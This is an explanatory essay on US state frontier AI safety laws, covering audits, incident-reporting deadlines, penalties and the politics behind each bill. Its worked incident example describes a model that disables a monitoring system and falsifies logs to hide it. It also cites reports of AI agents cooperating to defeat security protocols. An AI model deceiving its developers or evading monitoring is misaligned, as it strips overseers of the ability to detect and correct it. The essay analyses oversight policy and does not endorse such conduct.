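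The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version printed before final passage, would require a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents but, if the developer insists, must read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

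The Illinois audit requirement restores much of SB 1047's audit but not the standard that auditors would have applied. Under both texts, the auditor checks whether the developer has met its legal duties. SB 1047's duties included taking reasonable care and not releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the precautions were adequate. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework and met the disclosure rules, so a developer with a poor framework could get a clean report.

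The Illinois audit still addresses a weakness in SB 53. In California, a company's own employees are the people most likely to know that it has broken its framework. Illinois adds an outside auditor who has read the company's internal documents. The developer must publish the audit report, so regulators in California and New York will be able to use it too.

All three states let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard that the state has accepted. Under the engrossed Illinois bill, that standard would also have to require equivalent independent audits. Federal agencies therefore could not displace the state's audit requirement just by setting up an incident-reporting system, though Congress could still preempt the law.

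Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes two smaller additions in the Illinois law, stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and a ban on local AI regulation. California's law also overrides local rules, but only those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### One incident in three states

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and offers its frontier model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers discover that a model the company uses internally has been falsifying logs to hide that it had switched off a monitoring system. The model did this outside of testing, and the engineers conclude that it demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Although nobody has been hurt, the event is a critical safety incident because the model used deception against its developer's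 monitoring.

**New York.** The company must report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the engineers had convincing evidence the Friday before, the deadline would be earlier.

Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, which again falls at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The Illinois Senate GOP's summary, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), names the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General as recipients.

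**California.** The company has until Tuesday, March 16, to report to the Office of Emergency Services.

The incident reports can be short. Each gives the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and, on the reporting forms, whether it involved internal use. The company can amend its reports as it learns more. If the company does a new assessment of the risk from using the model internally, it must send a summary to all three states on its regular schedule.

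If the incident had posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have had until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2, to alert an appropriate authority. None of the three laws designates a single agency to receive this alert, but a public safety agency with jurisdiction would qualify. A careful company would still file the ordinary reports afterwards.

In practice, companies will follow the New York and Illinois deadlines, since a company that has written a report for New York by Thursday has little reason to wait another 12 days to send it to California. The longer deadline in California's SB 53 will therefore matter less from 2027 than it did in 2026. If the company reported to none of the three states, its maximum penalty for a first violation would be $1 million in each. The $3 million total is 0.15 percent of its revenue, so the fines alone are a weak deterrent. A public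 lawsuit over a hidden incident might cost the company more in lost customers.

### What outsiders can learn about SB 53's first year

SB 53 makes it hard for outsiders to judge how it worked in 2026. Frameworks and transparency reports are public, so anyone can check whether a developer has published them and whether it has later weakened its commitments. But incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a lack of public information about incidents doesn't show that none were reported to the Office of Emergency Services.

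Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies were involved. New York's first summary is due a year later.

Enforcement is easier to observe, because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a penalty. But the lack of a lawsuit would be poor evidence that developers complied. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and without audits the office depends heavily on company statements and on employees who come forward. Outside groups can accuse a developer of breaking its framework, but they can't demand the internal records that would show whether it did.

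### A retreat in content, or a first step?

The strongest evidence for a retreat is that Democratic legislatures demanded less in the bills they passed after 2024. In 2024 one passed a bill with a release ban, audits, a shutdown requirement and liability for damages. In 2025 another passed a bill that kept only the release ban, and then agreed to remove it. The Illinois legislature restored audits in 2026 but none of the other provisions.

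State regulation of frontier AI became stronger, judged by the laws Democratic governors signed. No state had a frontier AI law in September 2024. California had a disclosure law a year later, New York then added a shorter deadline and a regulator with rulemaking power, and Illinois added an audit requirement. Each new law was stricter than the last in at least one important way. The signed laws are a more relevant measure of what developers must do than SB 1047, which never took effect.

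The state laws also compare well with the federal policy that Trump revoked. They don't require notice of training plans, as Biden's reporting rule did, but they do require developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which his rule did not. If repealing Biden's order was a retreat, it is hard to call SB 53 one too.

Supporters of SB 53 see it as "a critical first step," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They can point to the legislature's finding that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but some were not reporting consistently or in enough detail. SB 53 turned these voluntary promises into legal obligations. After seeing several years of frameworks and incident summaries, lawmakers will know more about what a mandatory standard should contain. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)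 describes the Illinois audit as the next stage, a move from transparency to verification. The audit requirement came only nine months after Newsom signed SB 53.

That argument is stronger for California than for New York, whose legislature had already passed a ban on dangerous releases and then gave it up. It also depends on disclosure revealing the problems that later laws need to fix, which the narrow definition of an incident makes less likely. If a state hears about stolen model weights only after someone has died, it will learn little from near misses. Adding near misses to the definition would be an easy improvement, and it would not require the state to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

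The legislature's findings also fit the industry-pressure explanation, which predicts that laws will stay close to what developers already do. The leading companies were already publishing frameworks. The Illinois audit requirement fits that explanation less well, because every large developer must open its internal records to an outside auditor each year and publish the result.

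## Why did California and New York pass frontier laws only after the 2024 election?

California's legislature passed a frontier bill before the election, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York had no such bill to vote on until March 2025. So the dates alone don't show that either state took up frontier safety because Trump won. Newsom's decision to sign a related bill a year after his veto still needs explaining, as do Governor Hochul's heavy cuts to New York's bill before she accepted it.

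### The fight over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published a first outline of a frontier safety law in September 2023, a month before Biden signed his AI order. Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, on February 7, 2024. He said that it drew heavily on Biden's order and that he was acting because Congress had not passed a law. The state Senate approved the bill 32 to 1 in May.

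Opposition grew over the summer, even though the bill became weaker. On August 15, Wiener amended it in response to advice from the industry, removing a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved it again the next day, 30 to 9. About three months earlier, only one senator had voted against it.

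Supporters and opponents of the bill did not divide by party. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, supported it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. OpenAI and Meta objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. At least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

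The people who later formed the tech-right coalition were also split over SB 1047. Elon Musk supported the bill, while Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied against it.

Opposition within Newsom's own party made it politically easier for him to veto the bill. At least nine California Democrats in Congress opposed it, including Ro Khanna and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Tech Policy Press describes their objections as a blow to the bill's chances. Pluribus News reported that observers expected the veto, which followed intense lobbying by both sides.

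### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, 37 days before the election. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the public could get "a false sense of security."
- It imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks, without considering whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.
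- Its rules did not rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The first two reasons are in tension. If small models are also dangerous, a bill should cover more of them, but the second reason is that the bill already demanded too much. The second reason also fits poorly with the risks that worried Wiener, because a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon may not be deployed in any setting that a regulator would have classified as high-risk.

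Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe to act, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He also pointed to work already under way, including the federal AI Safety Institute's guidance on national security risks.

Fortune (2024) reported that the technology industry tried to defeat the bill. Google thanked Newsom after the veto, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Neither fact proves that companies changed his mind, though by his own count 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California.

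### What the veto is evidence for

A Democratic governor vetoed the frontier safety bill while Biden was president and the tech-right coalition held no federal power. Partisan turnover therefore cannot explain the bill's failure, though it could still explain the federal retreat from AI safety policy.

It is much less clear that the veto also shows a general loss of support. Three quarters of the voting members of each chamber had backed the bill. In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content), according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). One of them, SB 896, required the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. Newsom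 signed SB 896 on the same day as the veto, which he would have had little reason to do if he were giving up on AI risk.

Polls on Californians' support for SB 1047 are inconclusive. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that support rose from about 59 percent in July 2024 to about 70 percent in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28 percent in favor after telling respondents that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Question wording probably explains most of the gap.

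The industry-pressure explanation fits better. Opposition in the Senate grew while companies were lobbying, concessions did not satisfy the industry, and the governor then sided with the bill's opponents. But sincere doubts about a new kind of regulation would have produced much the same record, and Democrats such as Khanna may have had those doubts. The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Enough senators had voted for the bill to meet that threshold, but the Assembly had passed it with 48 votes and would have needed 54.

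### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom announced a replacement process on the day of the veto. He asked Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, to help develop rules based on a scientific study of frontier models and their risks. He also promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session.

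The choice of Li was awkward for supporters of SB 1047 because she had campaigned against the bill. Her AI startup, World Labs, had also raised $230 million, as Fortune noted. But the date of the announcement matters more here than the membership, because Newsom set up the process that led to SB 53 before the presidential election.

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, after Trump's victory but 13 days before he took office. The experts, by then called the Joint California AI Policy Working Group, published their report that June. The report made recommendations on using evidence in policymaking, weighing transparency against security risks, and how much regulation was appropriate, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In a joint statement, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar summed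 up the report's principles as transparency and "trust but verify."

Their summary explains the design of SB 53 fairly well. The law provides the transparency but much less of the verification, since it doesn't require an outside audit.

Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that Wiener tailored SB 53 to win Newsom's support. Supporters said the bill included feedback from industry and experts, according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). The Hill reports that California Democrats in Congress had openly raised concerns about SB 1047 but put up less resistance to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

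Other companies still fought the bill. GovTech describes a last-ditch campaign on which some of the industry's largest companies spent millions. The Senate gave the bill final approval on September 13, 2025, by 29 votes to 8, close to the 30 to 9 vote for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly one year after the veto.

The bills' content can explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, since Wiener left the strictest parts of the first bill out of the second. The mere presence of lobbying cannot explain the different outcomes, because companies lobbied in both years. The Senate votes on the two bills were similar, but support for strict rules could still have fallen, because SB 53 was the weaker bill.

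SB 53 addressed only some of Newsom's objections. It still defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, which he had criticized in 2024, and still does not consider whether a particular use is high-risk. But its yearly recommendations for updates met his call for adaptability, and his complaint about "stringent standards" mostly no longer applied once developers could set their own. This suggests that strictness had been a bigger obstacle than the method of choosing which models to cover.

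### Did the election cause SB 53?

Newsom cited federal inaction as a reason for signing SB 53. In a release, his office called the law particularly important given "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy." In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) offered the law as a blueprint for others "in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework." He asked the legislature to align SB 53 with any federal standards that were at least as protective, while keeping the law's "high bar."

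Those words could support the substitution argument, in which California regulated because Trump had withdrawn. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) makes that argument openly, claiming that the White House had only encouraged developers to move fast and that states were therefore responding to the risks. A change between Newsom's two messages also seems to fit the argument. In 2024, he cited the federal AI Safety Institute as a source of expert guidance still to come. By September 2025, the Commerce Department had renamed the institute and turned it toward national security testing, and he no longer mentioned it.

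Yet in 2024, under a Democratic president, Newsom had already raised the possibility that Congress would not act. In his 2025 message, he said a comprehensive national framework was missing, but there had been none under Biden either. He did not name Trump or complain about the repeal of Biden's order. The working group and the promise of a new bill both came before the election, and Wiener had been trying to pass a frontier law since 2023.

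Newsom would probably have signed a disclosure law of this kind if Harris had won. The dates make this look more certain than it is, because a Harris administration might have strengthened the Safety Institute or proposed a federal law, and developers could then have asked California to wait. The election may have made his decision to sign easier without causing it.

SB 53 is fairly good evidence against the general-retreat explanation. California, a Democratic-led state outside the coalition's control, rejected frontier legislation in 2024 but accepted a milder version in 2025, against the coalition's stated wishes.

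### How New York's bill became law

New York began later, so it offers no comparison from before the election. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, a fellow Democrat, introduced a Senate version on March 27. Trump had revoked Biden's order six weeks before the first version appeared, so New York's law, unlike California's first bill, could have been a response to federal withdrawal.

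New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, with its ban on dangerous releases intact, while Congress was still considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The threat of a moratorium evidently did not deter legislators.

Hochul then took nearly all of the time she had to decide on the bill. A New York bill can die at the end of the year if the governor leaves it unsigned, which is called a pocket veto. The technology industry lobbied against the bill during those months. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Bloomberg Law noted that Hochul was still considering the New York bill.

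Hochul eventually proposed an almost complete rewrite of the RAISE Act, modeled on California's law. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from the California text but keep several stricter provisions. On December 11, Trump signed his order against state AI laws. Hochul signed RAISE on December 19 on the condition that the legislature pass the agreed chapter amendments.

Hochul signed the bill eight days after Trump's order. She had to act by the end of December whatever Trump did, which explains the timing more simply than defiance does. Her decision to sign is more informative than the timing, because she could have used the order as an excuse to let the bill die.

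Legislators introduced the amendments on January 6 and 8, 2026. The Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, and Hochul signed the amendments on March 27.

### Why Hochul cut the bill

Industry lobbying, the federal threat and a wish to match California could each have led Hochul to weaken RAISE. Each explanation fits some of her changes better than others.

| Provision | Industry lobbying | Federal threat | Matching California |
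|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous releases removed | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Large developers defined by revenue instead of computing costs | Fits for companies with little revenue | Little connection | Fits closely |
| Maximum penalties cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million | Fits | Fits | Fits for first violations only |
| 72-hour incident deadline kept | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
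| New state office, paid for by large developers | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Nobody got everything they wanted, and the last two rows show what legislators won in return for the cuts.

The **federal threat** is the weakest of the three explanations. The December order described the kind of state law the administration would challenge, so a governor who feared a challenge would have minimized new burdens on developers. Hochul instead accepted a permanent regulator and a shorter deadline than California's. The task force's arrival did not lead to further cuts either. The 72-hour deadline, the new office and the lower penalties were already in the January bills and were still there in March.

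The cuts would also have done little to protect the law in court. Lawyers have suggested that opponents could challenge RAISE as compelled speech, arguing that it forces companies to publish statements against their will. Removing the release ban does not address that argument because the publication duties remain.

Federal warnings began before the December order, however. The moratorium debate and the Action Plan had made the administration's hostility obvious by July, and Hochul could have had that in mind when she asked for changes. The date of her first rewrite would help establish whether the December order could have prompted it. The rewrite was modeled on a California bill that legislators finished in mid-September, so her office could have drafted it well before the order.

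A wish to match California best explains the wording of New York's law, which copies California's text and revenue threshold. Hochul also had a practical reason to match it, because two different sets of rules would cost developers more without necessarily making their models safer.

But wanting to match California doesn't explain why Governor Hochul weakened New York's bill to do it. She could have signed the June bill and left developers to comply with the stricter of the two laws. **Industry lobbying** probably influenced that choice, since companies that can no longer stop a bill have good reason to ask for the mildest version already in force elsewhere. The two explanations are hard to separate because SB 53 itself included industry feedback, so copying it also gave the industry some of what it had won in California. "Matching California" may just have been the most respectable argument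 for what lobbyists wanted.

In both states the legislature passed a stricter bill than the governor would accept. New York legislators passed a release ban seven months after Trump's victory, so a general loss of support among Democratic politicians is less likely. This suggests that frontier bills lost their strongest provisions when they reached governors. A governor is responsible for the whole state's economy, and companies lobbying a governor need to persuade only one person.

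### California returns to the subject in 2026

California addressed the missing verification on September 9, 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. In the California State Senate's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote SB 813, described independent evaluation as one of the main recommendations of Newsom's expert group. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry could not "simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

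The two laws regulate auditors, and neither requires an AI developer to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains the system, which has two levels:

- AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law to register with the state's Government Operations Agency, starting January 1, 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would compromise their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years.
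- SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status as independent verification organizations. They must show that they have the expertise to assess AI risks.

SB 813 gives developers a modest incentive to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive. The state must also try to avoid duplicate work by accepting suitable reports that a company prepared under similar rules. A report for the Illinois audit might qualify, but the agency would first have to compare the requirements.

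The compromise was again mild. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law gave the work to an existing agency. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed both bills because they would add a California system while national and international standards were developing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, though according to CIO Dive it would have preferred a federal requirement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she expected more mandatory audits to follow.

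Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom decided that their timetable was too slow. His order of September 18, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), moved the opening of the auditor registry forward by about a year, to December 1, 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* lists four further measures that he asked state agencies to study with experts:

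- stationing independent auditors inside frontier AI companies;
- requiring outside verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring an emergency "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent tests of whether it works;
- making developers report more kinds of loss-of-control incident.

Much of this list resembled Wiener's SB 1047. Two years after vetoing that bill, Newsom was asking whether California needed versions of its shutdown requirement, outside audits and broader definition of an incident. He named the experts on September 23, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026).

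The order is the clearest evidence in either state's history for the events explanation. In its preamble, Newsom cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and cases of AI agents working together "to defeat security protocols." Announcing the order, he said he wanted mandatory reporting of incidents like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His message on SB 53 a year earlier mentioned no particular AI incident.

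Party politics was also involved. The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* quotes Newsom telling House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, to "return from vacation" and pass a national law. The midterm elections were less than seven weeks away. On September 30, Newsom signed more AI bills and joked that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House," according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). One of them, AB 1864, requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers and check the genetic material they sell, which would make it harder to turn a dangerous AI-generated design into a real pathogen.

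Newsom had been arguing with Trump long before September 2026, so partisanship is a poor explanation for why he accelerated the audit system that month. The recent incidents explain the timing better, but they explain SB 813 itself less well, because the experts had already recommended outside evaluation in 2025.

The agencies' recommendations were due on November 16, 2026. The order does not require any company to install a kill switch, and a binding requirement would need a new law. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign one.

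## Did other Democratic-led states follow?

By the start of December 2026, only one other Democratic-led state, Illinois, had joined California and New York in passing a full frontier law. Connecticut had passed part of one, and the Massachusetts Senate had approved a stricter bill that was still in negotiation. Democrats held trifectas in 16 states that year, so most of the states where the tech-right coalition had no power to block a frontier law did not pass one. Federal pressure may even have changed what Democratic legislators did in Colorado and Virginia.

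### How SB 315 passed in Illinois

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed her Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on February 3, 2026. It went to the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later and got no further, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3312* (2026). In May she revived it by replacing the whole text of SB 315, a January 2025 bill to amend a state law on predatory loans, with her AI bill, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). This saved time because SB 315 had already been through its first two readings in the Senate.

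The bill then passed both chambers within 16 days. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that Edly-Allen filed the new text on May 11, the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. All five opponents were Republicans, but the Republican leaders of both chambers became sponsors. They did so only on the day of the House vote, when it carried little political risk.

One of them, Senate leader John Curran, had objected that nothing in the first draft would stop his "next-door neighbor" from working as an auditor. Edly-Allen accepted amendments that delayed the effective date and set out who could do an audit, what it should include and how auditors must protect company secrets. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* attributes these changes to the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit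 that favors regulation.

Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, still objected that the audit would be too expensive for small companies. That objection is weak, because the audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. He also complained that Illinois had departed from a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation.

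Asked about Trump's order against state AI laws, Edly-Allen replied, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker was more partisan when he signed the bill on July 6. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress and the president had not passed a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests."

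Pritzker's remark fits the substitution argument, which holds that Democratic states regulate because Washington will not. The votes fit it less well, because every House Republican who voted supported the bill, which would be unusual if it were meant as resistance to Trump.

The events explanation also has some support. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, argued at the signing that the harms were no longer theoretical. He cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility, and he alluded to Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April, after Edly-Allen had filed her first bill but before the legislature began serious work on it. So Mythos cannot be why she wrote the bill, but it may be part of why the bill moved so quickly in May. OpenAI's support for the bill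 is another plausible reason. MultiState found that AI safety advocates had expected to stay out of big political fights in 2026.

### A fragment in Connecticut

Connecticut's Democratic legislature took up only one part of the California model, whistleblower protections for employees of frontier developers, which it included in a broader bill, SB 5. Brennen notes that the bill did not require developers to assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents or hire auditors.

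Whistleblower protection is less useful when companies don't have to publish a safety framework. Connecticut doesn't require one, so its law doesn't give employees any published commitments to hold a company to.

### A stricter bill in Massachusetts

Senator Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been trying to pass a frontier AI bill since 2025. In October 2025, a committee approved his separate bill, Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 2630* (2025), and sent it to the Senate's budget committee, Ways and Means. It was still there in April 2026, according to Legilist's *S 2630* (2025).

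On July 16, 2026, the Ways and Means Committee put frontier AI rules into Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026), a rewrite of Governor Maura Healey's economic development bill, and approved it 16 to 0. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the full Senate passed the bill just after midnight on July 24. By then the bill also covered housing, electric bicycles and happy hours, and included $75 million to support the development and use of AI.

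The base text required large frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and let the Attorney General sue those that broke the rules. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) contains the text of Amendment 471, which senators added during the debate. The Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026) describes two new duties for large developers. They would need an independent audit of their compliance, much as in Illinois, and would have to let outsiders test their models in depth every four months for remaining catastrophic risk.

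The Massachusetts tests, held every four months, would address the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which measures a company mainly against its own framework. Massachusetts evaluators would judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's guidelines (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The thresholds for casualties and property damage would be almost the same as California's. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI, which opposes the tests, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts tests to taking apart and reassembling the engine.

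Under the Massachusetts bill, the state would publish the evaluators' findings but could not use them to halt a model's development. The bill is therefore weaker than SB 1047, which would have banned dangerous releases, but it would still be stricter than any frontier AI law now in force.

The AI rules can become law only if both the House and Governor Healey accept them. Healey left them out of her own proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state. On November 16, the bill was with a conference committee, six legislators who negotiate a single text for both chambers. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reports that the committee has until January 5, 2027, and that outsiders had little idea how the talks were going. Neither chamber held a roll call on any bill in the following two weeks, according to Katzen's *Beacon Hill Roll Call* (2026) and the Daily Hampshire Gazette's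 *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026).

Attaching the rules to a popular spending bill helped them through the Senate, but it makes them easy to drop. The negotiators could remove the AI section in private and keep the rest of the bill, and no legislator would have to vote against AI safety. If that happens, it will be hard to tell whether the House disliked the rules, Healey wanted them out, or the negotiators traded them for something else.

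### Little movement in New Jersey

New Jersey started late. Its main bill, which would require certain AI developers to make disclosures to the Attorney General, reached a Senate committee on June 11, 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 4446* (2026) showed no vote on it by July. Members of the Assembly introduced an identical bill, listed in LegiScan's *NJ A5275* (2026), the same month. The state's legislative session runs through 2027, so the bills could carry over into that year.

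An older New Jersey bill, from January 2026, would have a state office set minimum requirements for an AI safety test and would require companies to report the results every year. According to BillTrack50's summary (2026), an "artificial intelligence company" would include any business or public agency that merely uses AI technology in the state, so a bakery with a chatbot on its website might have to take the test. That makes it not really a frontier bill. It was still in committee in March.

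### The Colorado AI Act was about discrimination

Colorado is the best-known case of a Democratic-led state backing down on AI regulation, but its 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, addressed algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment that results from the use of AI) rather than catastrophic risk. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and companies that used the systems had to manage the risk and assess the effects each year.

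xAI sued on April 9, 2026, less than three months before the act was due to take effect. National Law Review (2026) sets out its four arguments:

- **Free speech.** The act would force xAI to change what its chatbot, Grok, tells people so that the answers fit Colorado's view of fairness. It would also force the company to publish statements against its will.
- **Interstate commerce.** The act applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it. xAI said it might have to retrain its models for the whole country, a burden far greater than any benefit to Colorado.
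- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "reasonable care" and "algorithmic discrimination" were too unclear for a company to know how to comply.
- **Equal protection.** The act exempted AI systems that people used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which xAI said allowed unequal treatment by race and other characteristics.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 and argued only the last of these grounds. It said the act both permitted discrimination, through the diversity exemption, and in effect required it. A company that had to remove statistical differences between groups would need to adjust its model with race or sex in mind, which in hiring or admissions could mean treating some people worse. Harmeet Dhillon, the department's civil rights chief, said the act forced companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology," CNA reported.

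None of the Justice Department's reasoning applies to SB 53, RAISE or SB 315, because those laws do not require developers to equalize results between groups. Two of xAI's arguments could be reused against these laws, which also require companies to publish statements and affect models built in other states. But Colorado replaced its act in May before any ruling, so the case set no precedent for or against frontier laws.

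The lawsuits may have sped up Colorado's retreat, but AI discrimination rules were already losing political support before xAI sued. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News describes state lawmakers backing away from broad AI bills, including some on bias, after governors had vetoed or derailed them as too hard on the industry. Brennen writes of a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. In the same months, Illinois passed its frontier law almost without opposition. Colorado's retreat from discrimination rules is therefore poor evidence of a retreat from frontier safety.

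### Virginia and the broadband money

Virginia comes closer to being an example of federal pressure on a Democratic-led state. Democrats took full control there in January 2026, a month after Trump's order threatened states with the loss of broadband funds. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat influenced Virginia lawmakers' decision to hold back on AI legislation in that year's session.

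If so, the threat worked even though legislators could not know which bills would put the money at risk. The Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. This uncertainty may deter a cautious legislature more than a clear rule would, because a clear rule leaves some bills safe.

However, the report covers AI legislation in general, and Virginia was not close to passing a frontier law. The closest Virginia bills in Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) are HB 797 and SB 384, which concern independent verification organizations, the kind of outside evaluator that California recognized in September. Virginia may have given up a first step toward frontier regulation, but there is little reason to think it gave up a law like SB 53.

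### Why so few states acted

Democratic legislators were willing to regulate AI in 2026. Brennen found that most Democratic trifectas had enacted some kind of AI law by July 1. However, few of those laws were about frontier models, which needs explaining.

Federal pressure partly explains why so few states followed. In 2025, California and New York each passed a frontier law and a law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to act as a friend or partner. Trump's December order then exempted child safety from the federal campaign against state AI laws. In the first half of 2026, six Democratic trifectas and eight Republican ones passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar, while only Illinois passed a full frontier law. We would expect this if legislators moved toward subjects the White House had promised to leave alone. But parents worry about chatbots regardless of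 federal policy, and Brennen thinks child safety would have attracted attention anyway. Illinois also faced the same federal threat as other states, yet only five of its legislators voted against its frontier law.

**Industry pressure** is easiest to see in Massachusetts. OpenAI and Google opposed the four-monthly tests while Anthropic supported them, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In Illinois, where OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, it passed in weeks. The contrast suggests that a frontier bill moves fastest when the largest developers accept it. But Finegold's earlier bill sat in committee for nine months before anyone proposed the tests, and the Senate then approved them despite the opposition. Industry opposition therefore doesn't explain the slow start in Massachusetts, though it may still defeat the rules.

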